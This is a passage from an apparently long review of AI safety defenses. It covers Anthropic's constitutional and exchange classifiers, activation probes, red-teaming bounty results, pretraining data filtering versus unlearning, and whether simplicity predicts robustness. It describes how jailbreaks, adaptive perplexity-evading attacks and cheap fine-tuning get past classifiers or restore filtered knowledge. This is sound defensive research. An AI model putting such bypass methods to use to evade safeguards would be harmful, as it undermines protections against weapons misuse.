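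The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of conversations where an attack succeeded, and in 15.1% of those where none did. The published method doesn't specify when to stop a conversation, so Pratap and colleagues had to supply that rule, and another version might do better. They also ran no conversations without the monitor, so the 42.1% doesn't show whether it helped.

Safety training mattered more than any of the single-turn defenses in this test. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no added defense, and the other two remained the weakest under every defense. But this protection did not carry over to longer conversations. Attacks succeeded in 75.7% of four-turn conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and 5.0% of those with OLMo 3.1, both among the four models that had refused every prompt.

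### A written list becomes a classifier

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of a classifier in commercial use. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main concern was the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in such a field. A person without expertise would need many correct answers to carry out a complex process, so one leaked answer is much less dangerous than such a method.

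The classifiers start from a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side and acquiring restricted chemicals on the forbidden side. Training then takes several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
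2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
3. A model writes new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and the developers add ordinary conversations collected from contractors.
4. The developers fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify responses.

The output classifier has to work while the response is still appearing on the user's screen. At each token it therefore predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. Its loss is

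$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\,|\,t_{1:T'})\big)$$

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and the sum penalizes wrong predictions at each of the T tokens. The other term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far during training. If the prediction passes a threshold, the software stops the response.

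Sharma and colleagues call their approach simple, and from the outside it is, since the system checks the prompt and the response and leaves the protected model unchanged. But the checks depend on two more language models, a written policy, a process for generating training data, carefully chosen thresholds and the software that connects these parts. One red teamer's apparent universal jailbreak was actually caused by a bug in that software, which let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

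Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants knew how the system was built and tried to make it answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave, and nine contained answers to more than six at that level. The most successful participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to six questions across all of their reports.

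This version, which red teamers spent thousands of hours attacking, could not have been deployed because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary requests will also block many attacks simply because it refuses so much. The team then built a second version that used less compute, with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds, aimed only at chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training.

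### Classifiers compared with safety training

Sharma and colleagues also compared the outside filter with safety training on the same prompts, a random tenth of those from the red teaming:

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, an input classifier and an output classifier | 0.5% |

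Safety training made little difference on these prompts, and the input classifier made by far the largest difference. The comparison is biased against the classifiers, because the participants had written the prompts to get past them. It also understates how dangerous an unprotected model is. Many participants had rewritten the questions to look harmless, so even a model with no protection gave few harmful answers.

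In early experiments, the team had tried building the defense into the model by training it on successful attacks. The resulting behavior did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Kim and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained never to write "purple".

The classifiers became more robust with larger models, more training data and more ways of altering the training examples. The team also tried a simpler option, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions to act as the classifier, with no fine-tuning. It stopped fewer attacks, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run than the classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

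### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for prompts and responses, because some prompts and responses looked harmless alone and their meaning was clear only when read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single "exchange classifier" that reads the response along with the prompt. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

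This design uses one classifier instead of the original's two, but it takes 50% more compute to run because a larger model now checks every response. To reduce the compute, Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier.

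A probe is a formula applied to the protected model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each token:

$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big)$$

Here ψ_t holds the activations at token t from all layers of the model, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

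The formula is simple, but training it well took two additions. Each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open in the same harmless way and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 0.5, because half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by

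$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where z̄_t is the probe's score before σ, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless now count for almost nothing, so it can give the opening a low score without penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping a response. On recorded jailbreak attempts, leaving out either addition made the probe less accurate.

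A probe falls between an outside filter and a defense built into the model. Like a filter, it doesn't change the model's behavior, but it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on.

### What each addition bought

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older two-classifier design and red-teamed it along with the three new designs. Participants now had eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

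| System | Relative compute cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

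Reading the whole exchange probably made the classifier more robust. The rate of vulnerabilities fell by half, but the counts are small. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the older design, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between them and the older design a little under 5% of the time. The systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

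Splitting the work into two stages bought lower cost and no measurable robustness. If the larger classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+f$$

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage and f is the share of exchanges that it passes on. The small classifier cost about a third of a unit and passed on about 10%, for a total of 0.43, and 77% of that came from the first stage. The probe costs almost nothing and passed on 5.5%, which brings the total down to about 0.055. That is the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report for this step. The earlier saving, from 150 to 27.8 on their scale, owed more to a cheaper and newer second-stage model, which by itself cut the cost to a third.

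The probe may also have improved robustness. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red teaming, a probe combined with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than two classifiers together, even though the two classifiers used more compute. The probe and the classifier shared fewer errors than the two classifiers did, so each caught some of what the other missed. But the researchers chose how to weight the probe and the classifier on the same exchanges they used for the test, which inflates the result. Live red teaming found one vulnerability in the production system, but a system no better than the original would have had one or none about 15% of the time.

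The new design accounts for only a small part of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The rebuilt older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38% came from a different system with its own thresholds and list of forbidden content.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, compared with 4,720 on the 2025 prototype, and found no universal jailbreak. This result is more impressive in one respect, because the production system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and the prototype refused 44%. In the older design with two separate classifiers, testers found four methods for getting answers to all eight questions with at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such method in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

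Two of the attacks that got past the older classifiers also made the protected model much less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't treat this loss as a safeguard, because it varied so much that another attack might avoid most of it.

Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and don't report an attack of that kind on the production system.

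## Filtering the training data against removing knowledge afterwards

Once a company publishes a model's weights, outside classifiers no longer protect it, because anyone can run the model without them. A developer who doesn't want such an open-weight model to help with biological weapons, for example, can delete documents on the subject before pretraining or train the finished model to suppress what it has learned. In published tests, filtering has been harder to undo than later suppression, though the margin has varied widely and undoing the filtering still takes few resources.

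### How the two approaches work

Filtering takes four steps:

1. The developer collects documents on the dangerous subject and on harmless subjects close to it.
2. Software scores every document in the pretraining corpus, using a keyword list, a classifier trained on the examples, or both.
3. The software deletes documents that score above a threshold.
4. The developer pretrains a model from scratch on the rest, with the usual loss.

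Unlearning starts from a finished model. The usual baseline is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to minimize

$$L=\big\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

Here x_f is text on the dangerous subject and x_r is ordinary text. h_θ is the model's activations at a chosen layer, h_0 is the activations of a frozen copy at that layer, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text toward a meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

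Circuit breaking, which developers also use against jailbreaks, has a similar two-part loss. It trains small adapters at several layers until the activations for dangerous text are at right angles to the original ones, which is meant to scramble how the model processes that text.

Two other methods train against a simulated attacker. At each step, latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's activations that bring back the unwanted answers, then trains the model to resist those changes. TAR, a form of tamper-resistant training, simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the weights.

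### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with circuit breaking on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they pretrained on 550 billion tokens each. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute.

The researchers built the filter by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus. In the full pipeline, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled documents was used to determine which of the remaining 8% to delete. This screening used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model.

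Both filters relied mostly on simple word matching. The stronger one deleted every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. The weaker one did the same for most of pretraining and used the classifier only in the final stage, which concentrates on high-quality text.

The baselines were circuit breaking with and without latent adversarial training. The researchers left out TAR because it is delicate and takes a lot of compute, and because in earlier tests it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. The comparison therefore includes no method that, like TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning.

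The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

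Before any tampering, the two approaches performed about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple choice and filtering slightly better on the other version of the test. But the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training baselines withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't affect the filtered models. A user could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to an unrelated task.

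Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But these were fairly weak models, which the researchers trained only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. A loss too small to see here might matter in a more capable model.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with deliberately false biology to the last stage of pretraining. They expected wrong beliefs to be harder to overwrite than gaps in knowledge are to fill. The false documents brought no convincing improvement and often raised the test score. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models use hints in the questions.

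### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking still failed to answer correctly.

The two safeguards therefore complement each other. Models with both were also better than models with only one at resisting prompts with worked examples and direct changes to their activations, and did about as well on the other tests. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

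The researchers are cautious about their main result too, because anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably run several thousand more. They think finding good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP data sets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make. Better attacks than theirs may also exist. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the measured resistance is partly an artifact of how the weights are represented, and that removing information does not guarantee slow recovery.

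Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data. They argue that filtering works better for scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or try to comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

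The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem with fine-tuning data. The experiment ranked 25,000 documents by their estimated influence on an unwanted behavior, removed the top 10% and trained again. For every behavior except refusal, this did no better than removing documents at random. The experiments on alignment midtraining showed that adding documents to shape behavior also has limits.

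### How simple is filtering?

Filtering looks simple by most of the measures used earlier. It uses the ordinary single-term loss and adds no parts to the finished model. Circuit breaking, by contrast, uses a two-part loss, adapters at several layers, and settings for each part.

Removing knowledge afterwards is simpler than filtering if the work before and around training is counted. A developer can apply RMU or circuit breaking to an existing model with a short fine-tuning run. Filtering that model's training data requires pretraining it again, as does any later change to the list of forbidden subjects. Filtering adds little work only for a developer who was going to pretrain a model anyway.

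Filtering also requires building a classifier to find the text to remove. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes six classifiers that Anthropic researchers tried for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was almost as accurate.

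Combining classifiers didn't help. Adding a list of dangerous names to the small model brought no consistent improvement, and adding Sonnet as a second step slightly raised the pretrained model's score on dangerous questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed from the synthetic ones they had used to test the classifiers, so a classifier that did best in the test could still filter poorly.

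With the small classifier alone, accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. It showed no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, while a token filter can delete just part of it, such as one sentence on a disease in a document about farming. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested token filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried instead to remove knowledge of medicine and keep knowledge of biology.

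Their simpler version leaves the text intact but drops medical tokens from the loss:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,\log P(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})$$

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens but never learns to predict them. The stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them at all.

Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering while harming biology ability less, and its effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the stricter version left a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the smallest model in the series used only about 900 times less compute than the largest, if training data grew in proportion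 to parameters.

The classifier was far more elaborate than a word list. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's activations into features, and had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and gave related neighboring tokens the same label. They then trained a small classifier on these labels, using a language model they had built for the purpose.

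Much of this precision may be unnecessary, since classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at filtering. Random errors were more harmful, and even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Deleting more text can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also makes the model worse at everything else.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with the stricter token filter needed 13 times as much text as those treated with RMU, models trained with the simpler token filter needed 3 times as much, and models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

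That last figure is far below the factor of more than ten in *Deep Ignorance*. The studies used different model sizes, baselines and definitions of recovery. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about a narrow subject, while Rathi and Radford measured how well the model predicted general medical text. Predicting such text depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model may pick up faster than facts.

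The stricter token filter made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, although removing knowledge might be expected to make this harder. After refusal training, this model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase on other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The token filter probably helped because the model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text.

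### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured how much money it costs to recover knowledge that filtering kept out of a model. Protein language models learn to predict hidden parts of a protein's sequence, much as other language models predict words. Developers usually release them openly, and leaving viruses out of the training data is already a common safeguard.

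The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size because the filtered models improved more slowly on viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other mutations.

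Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 GPU and cost $47 to $79. At every model size, it took no more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining.

The compute needed to restore the knowledge rose with model size, from 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ calculations) at 650 million parameters to 14–24 at 3 billion, or three to six times as much. The larger model needs about four times as much compute per token, which could account for the whole increase. The requirement rose faster between smaller models, so the knowledge may still be harder to restore in larger models, but these figures don't show that resistance would keep growing. The researchers also trained each model only once and used a single architecture.

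Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. That is realistic for proteins, whose sequences are mostly public, but good data on weapons may be much harder to get. Filtering may therefore protect a model mainly when the deleted documents are hard to find elsewhere.

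### Adding suppression to filtered pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a more elaborate pretraining method could beat filtering. They first delete the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents. In its simplest form, that step is

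$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on the deleted documents, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient to lower the loss, so adding it makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers brought each model's predictions of such papers back to the level of an unfiltered model:

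| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

*Averages over three fine-tuning runs. Higher means harder to undo.*

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times. Adding RMU afterwards helped much less at every model size. DETER had little effect on the largest model's predictions of general text, but it hurt the model's performance on biology questions more than document filtering did.

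At the largest model size, token filtering was only about twice as hard to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of nearly nine at 1.8 billion parameters. The difference may come from model size or from how much text each filter removed.

On the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi compared the extra stage, a simple form of reversed training, with six other ways of suppressing medical text, and none gave a better balance between resistance and general performance. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER needs separate averages for ordinary and reversed steps. Sharing them made the smallest model drastically worse at biology without making the medical knowledge any harder to restore. Reversed training without filtering also helped on that model, but combining the two worked much better.

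DETER therefore supplements filtering, and the evidence for it is limited to one subject and fairly small models, each pretrained once. Glarou and Jaggi point out that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. DETER's lead also depended on the measure. Its advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end of longer attacks on the two largest models.

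## How well earlier judgments of simplicity predicted the results

Simplicity was a poor guide to robustness in the comparisons reported above. Eight of them test it fairly, because someone had called one method simple beforehand, the same method was simpler whichever measure was used, and one method proved more robust. The simpler method won two of the eight. Eight cases are too few to show that simplicity makes a method fragile. Most of the researchers who called their methods simple had promised easier training, not resistance to distribution shifts or attacks.

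### What researchers claimed at the time

The best-known claim is about DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They used "stable" to describe the training run, and they called DPO simple because it has a single classification loss, generates no text during training, and needs almost no tuning.

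The DPO paper included one small test of distribution shift. The researchers trained models with DPO and PPO to summarize Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. At a slightly higher sampling temperature, the figures were 31% and 23%. The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO generalizes about as well as PPO and said a more comprehensive study was needed. They also asked whether a slight drop in quality late in training was overoptimization. A year later, some of them showed that DPO does overoptimize.

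The paper also compared two other pairs of methods, though not on robustness. It described RLHF as considerably more complex than supervised learning, because RLHF trains several models and generates text during training. It described best-of-n as a strong baseline that avoids PPO's training problems but takes too much computation to be practical, since every query needs n responses.

A year later, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, called their method simpler than DPO because it needs no reference model. Roitman puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters. But the benefit Meng and colleagues promised was better chat performance. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers, and its answers were not much longer.

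Dropping the reference model also removes the usual penalty for drifting from it. Meng and colleagues argued that a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models would keep the drift small, and they measured a low KL divergence in their own runs. Roitman warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive, but reports no test of this. Meng and colleagues also wrote that tuning was crucial for every method of this type, including DPO, which contradicts the 2023 claim that DPO needs hardly any tuning.

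A standard argument for DPO is still that it needs fewer models than PPO. *PILAF* (2025), a paper on collecting preference data, calls PPO highly resource-intensive because it loads four models, and presents DPO as the efficient alternative.

Only the early work on filters made a claim about attackers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, described perplexity filtering and paraphrasing as "promising, even if simple". Their perplexity filter caught almost every string produced by GCG, the gradient-based search. They then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to the quantity that the search minimizes:

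$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\mathrm{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{ppl}}$$

The first term rewards strings for making the model comply, and the second for looking like ordinary text. With α at 0.1, the strings almost always passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed a version that scores ten tokens at a time. Shortening the strings from 20 tokens to ten raised that share to 32%, and the attack then worked on 52% of requests before filtering. With a larger α, the strings stopped working as jailbreaks. The filter also flagged nearly one in ten ordinary prompts, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for a filter that rejects what it flags.

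They limited their claim to the search methods available in 2023 and said that stronger ones might change the result. Half a year later, an adapted attack got past such a filter in the "purple" test. Pratap and colleagues call the filter's separate failure against fluent prompts a failure of deployment, not design, because its proponents had already stated that limit. The narrow claim was accurate, but it was a mistake to rely on the filter for attacks it was not meant to stop.

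In March 2024, Kim and colleagues listed best-of-n and other checks on a model's output as simple defenses. They tested only the output filter and published the result in the same paper, so their judgment of simplicity doesn't count as a prediction for the "purple" test.

None of these statements gives simplicity as a reason to expect robustness against shifts or attacks. Jain and colleagues treated simplicity as closer to a drawback, as their "even if" shows.

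### A broader claim and the replies to it

In *Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Chris Leong made the more general argument that many people overcomplicated alignment research because they thought it required genius. He listed recent advances that used simple tools, several of which relied on linear probes, the simple formulas on a model's activations described earlier. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Another method on his list steers a model by saving its activations for a concept and adding them to later computations. Leong also included RLHF, although he conceded that PPO isn't simple.

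He offered two explanations for these successes. Neural networks seem to store many concepts as directions in their activations, so linear tools can find them. Current models are also capable and easy to steer, so researchers can use them as tools, for example to label the neurons of another model. He limited the argument to experimental work because he thought someone would already have found any simple solution to older theoretical problems.

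Joseph Bloom, who had published related research, replied that the post did not address the questions people disagree about. He asked whether these methods would still work on larger models, whether some of them mainly make AI more capable, and whether they would help against a model that deceives its developers. Leong answered that all of the methods were still very far from sufficient, and that some could be "a trap" if they worked up to a certain level and people came to rely on them. Another commenter thought that the field had been lucky because models trained to predict text are fairly well behaved by default, and that reinforcement learning would soon turn them into agents that look for shortcuts.

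In another exchange about how to test the idea, one participant suggested measuring how accurately a linear classifier can read a concept from a model's activations. Another replied with a harder test, erasing the concept and checking whether the model can still use it, including after more training. The second test comes closer to measuring robustness because it gives the model a chance to work around the erasure.

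Leong's list contains only successes, so it can't show how often simple methods fail. In a funding request, *Retroactive funding for Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, he acknowledged that the post might be overrated because of its optimistic message. The methods have had mixed results since. Leong noted that CCS had been less successful than people had hoped, but Anthropic's production classifier now uses a linear probe for its first stage.

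### Scoring the comparisons

The table lists the simpler method of each pair first. "Count" marks pairs whose order depends on how one measures simplicity. "Late" marks pairs for which no statement above described the first method as simple before the test.

| Pair | Simpler by | Test | Held up better | Predicted? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, PPO | Models, training runs | Safety, dialogue and code | PPO | No | |
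| DPO, PPO | Models, training runs | Eleven benchmarks, same preference data | PPO, slightly | No | |
| DPO, PPO | Models, training runs | Unfamiliar harmful requests | DPO, slightly | Yes | |
| Plain DPO, DPO with added parts | Objective, stages | Unfamiliar requests, changed preferences | Added parts, mostly | No | |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | Models, training runs | Games and mathematics | Neither, with good enough data | – | |
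| SFT, reinforcement learning | Models, training runs | Predicting own behavior on new questions | Reinforcement learning | No | |
| SFT, reinforcement learning | Models, training runs | Refusals without the chat template | Reinforcement learning, on two of three models | No | |
| Best-of-n, χ² selection | Settings | Drawing many responses | Disputed | – | |
| Exact output filter, five other defenses combined | Parts | Secrets in the system prompt | Output filter | Yes | |
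| Perplexity filter, trained classifiers | Training, data | Fixed list of jailbreaks | Classifiers | No | |
| SimPO, DPO | Models | Wide range of settings | SimPO | Yes | Count |
| ORPO, DPO | Models, training runs | Unfamiliar harmful requests | DPO | No | Count, late |
| REINFORCE, PPO | Models | Search agents | REINFORCE | Yes | Late |
| GRPO, PPO | Models | Search agents, refusals | GRPO when finished, PPO during training | – | Late |
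| Best-of-n, PPO | Training runs | Overoptimizing the same reward model | PPO, slightly | No | Late |
| Exact output filter, fine-tuning and input defenses | Parts | The word "purple" | Output filter | Yes | Late |
| Safety training alone, with classifiers added | Models | Red-team prompts | With classifiers | No | Count, late |
| One exchange classifier, two separate classifiers | Models | Red teaming | One classifier, probably | Yes | Count, late |
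| Data filtering, later suppression | Objective, finished model | Fine-tuning | Data filtering | Yes | Count, late |
| Document filtering, token filtering | Work before training | Fine-tuning | Token filtering | No | Late |

Seventeen of the 20 rows have a winner, and the simpler method won seven of them. It won two of the eight unmarked rows and five of the nine marked ones. One would expect a gap like this if people sometimes choose their measure of simplicity after seeing which method won. But if the marks were unrelated to which method won, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 22% of the time.

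Several of the marked rows could easily have been scored the other way. Sharma and colleagues called their classifiers simple, and by their judgment that row would be a hit instead of a miss. The data filtering row would change from a success to a failure if simplicity were measured by the work needed to change an existing model.

Even an unmarked success can depend on the test. Output filters also guarded secrets in the 2024 competition, but they failed under its rules, which let attackers win by guessing the secret.

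### How little the tally proves

If the simpler method had won five of the eight unmarked rows instead of two, it might have looked like support for simplicity. But if each result were a coin toss, the chance of five or more successes would be

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}\approx 36\%$$

The actual result is no stronger as evidence against simplicity, since two or fewer successes would occur by chance 14% of the time. With eight rows, simplicity would need at least seven successes for a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if simpler methods really did win 70% of the time, detecting this at the usual 5% level with 80% probability would take nearly 40 independent comparisons.

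The eight rows are also not independent. Three compare DPO with PPO and two compare SFT with reinforcement learning, often on related models. Counting each pair of methods once, by its majority result, leaves five cases, of which one is a success.

The rows are also not a random sample. Researchers choose which comparisons to run and publish, and listing different ones here would change the total. For example, adding the handwritten reminder that beat an optimized string would add a success for simplicity, and adding DETER would add a failure. A new method usually adds something to an old one, and a paper is more likely to appear if the addition helped, which probably biases the published record against simpler methods.

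The people running a test also tend to know one method better than the other, and in two comparisons of DPO and PPO, each team got better results from the method it had worked on most. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, their own method, did better than PPO. For dialogue, they used a PPO model that someone else had trained, and they could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. Xu and colleagues, whose paper is partly a guide to tuning PPO, trained PPO themselves on the same dialogue data and found that it did better than DPO.

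In at least five rows of the table, the researchers who ran the test had also built the winning method: the additions to DPO, the two rows on Anthropic's classifiers, and the two on filtering training data. They may have tuned the losing methods less carefully, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

Weak attackers can also distort the scores. In at least 13 of the 20 rows, nobody adapted an attack to the method under test. Adaptation can change the result completely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the attack success originally reported was near zero for many of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues retested.

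The length of the test also matters. Deep and colleagues warn against tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but by their own results even 100 rounds would have been too few to expose the sandwich defense.

Allowing more attempts can raise an attack success rate even without a jailbreak. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. On Vicuna, 58% of requests succeeded within five attempts and 98% within 80. On GPT-4o, which is better protected, the rate rose only from 7% to 11%. If one defense is tested with five attempts per request and another with 80, the first may look stronger for that reason alone. Luo and Han therefore gave every attack in a group the same number of attempts.

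### Other properties that might predict robustness

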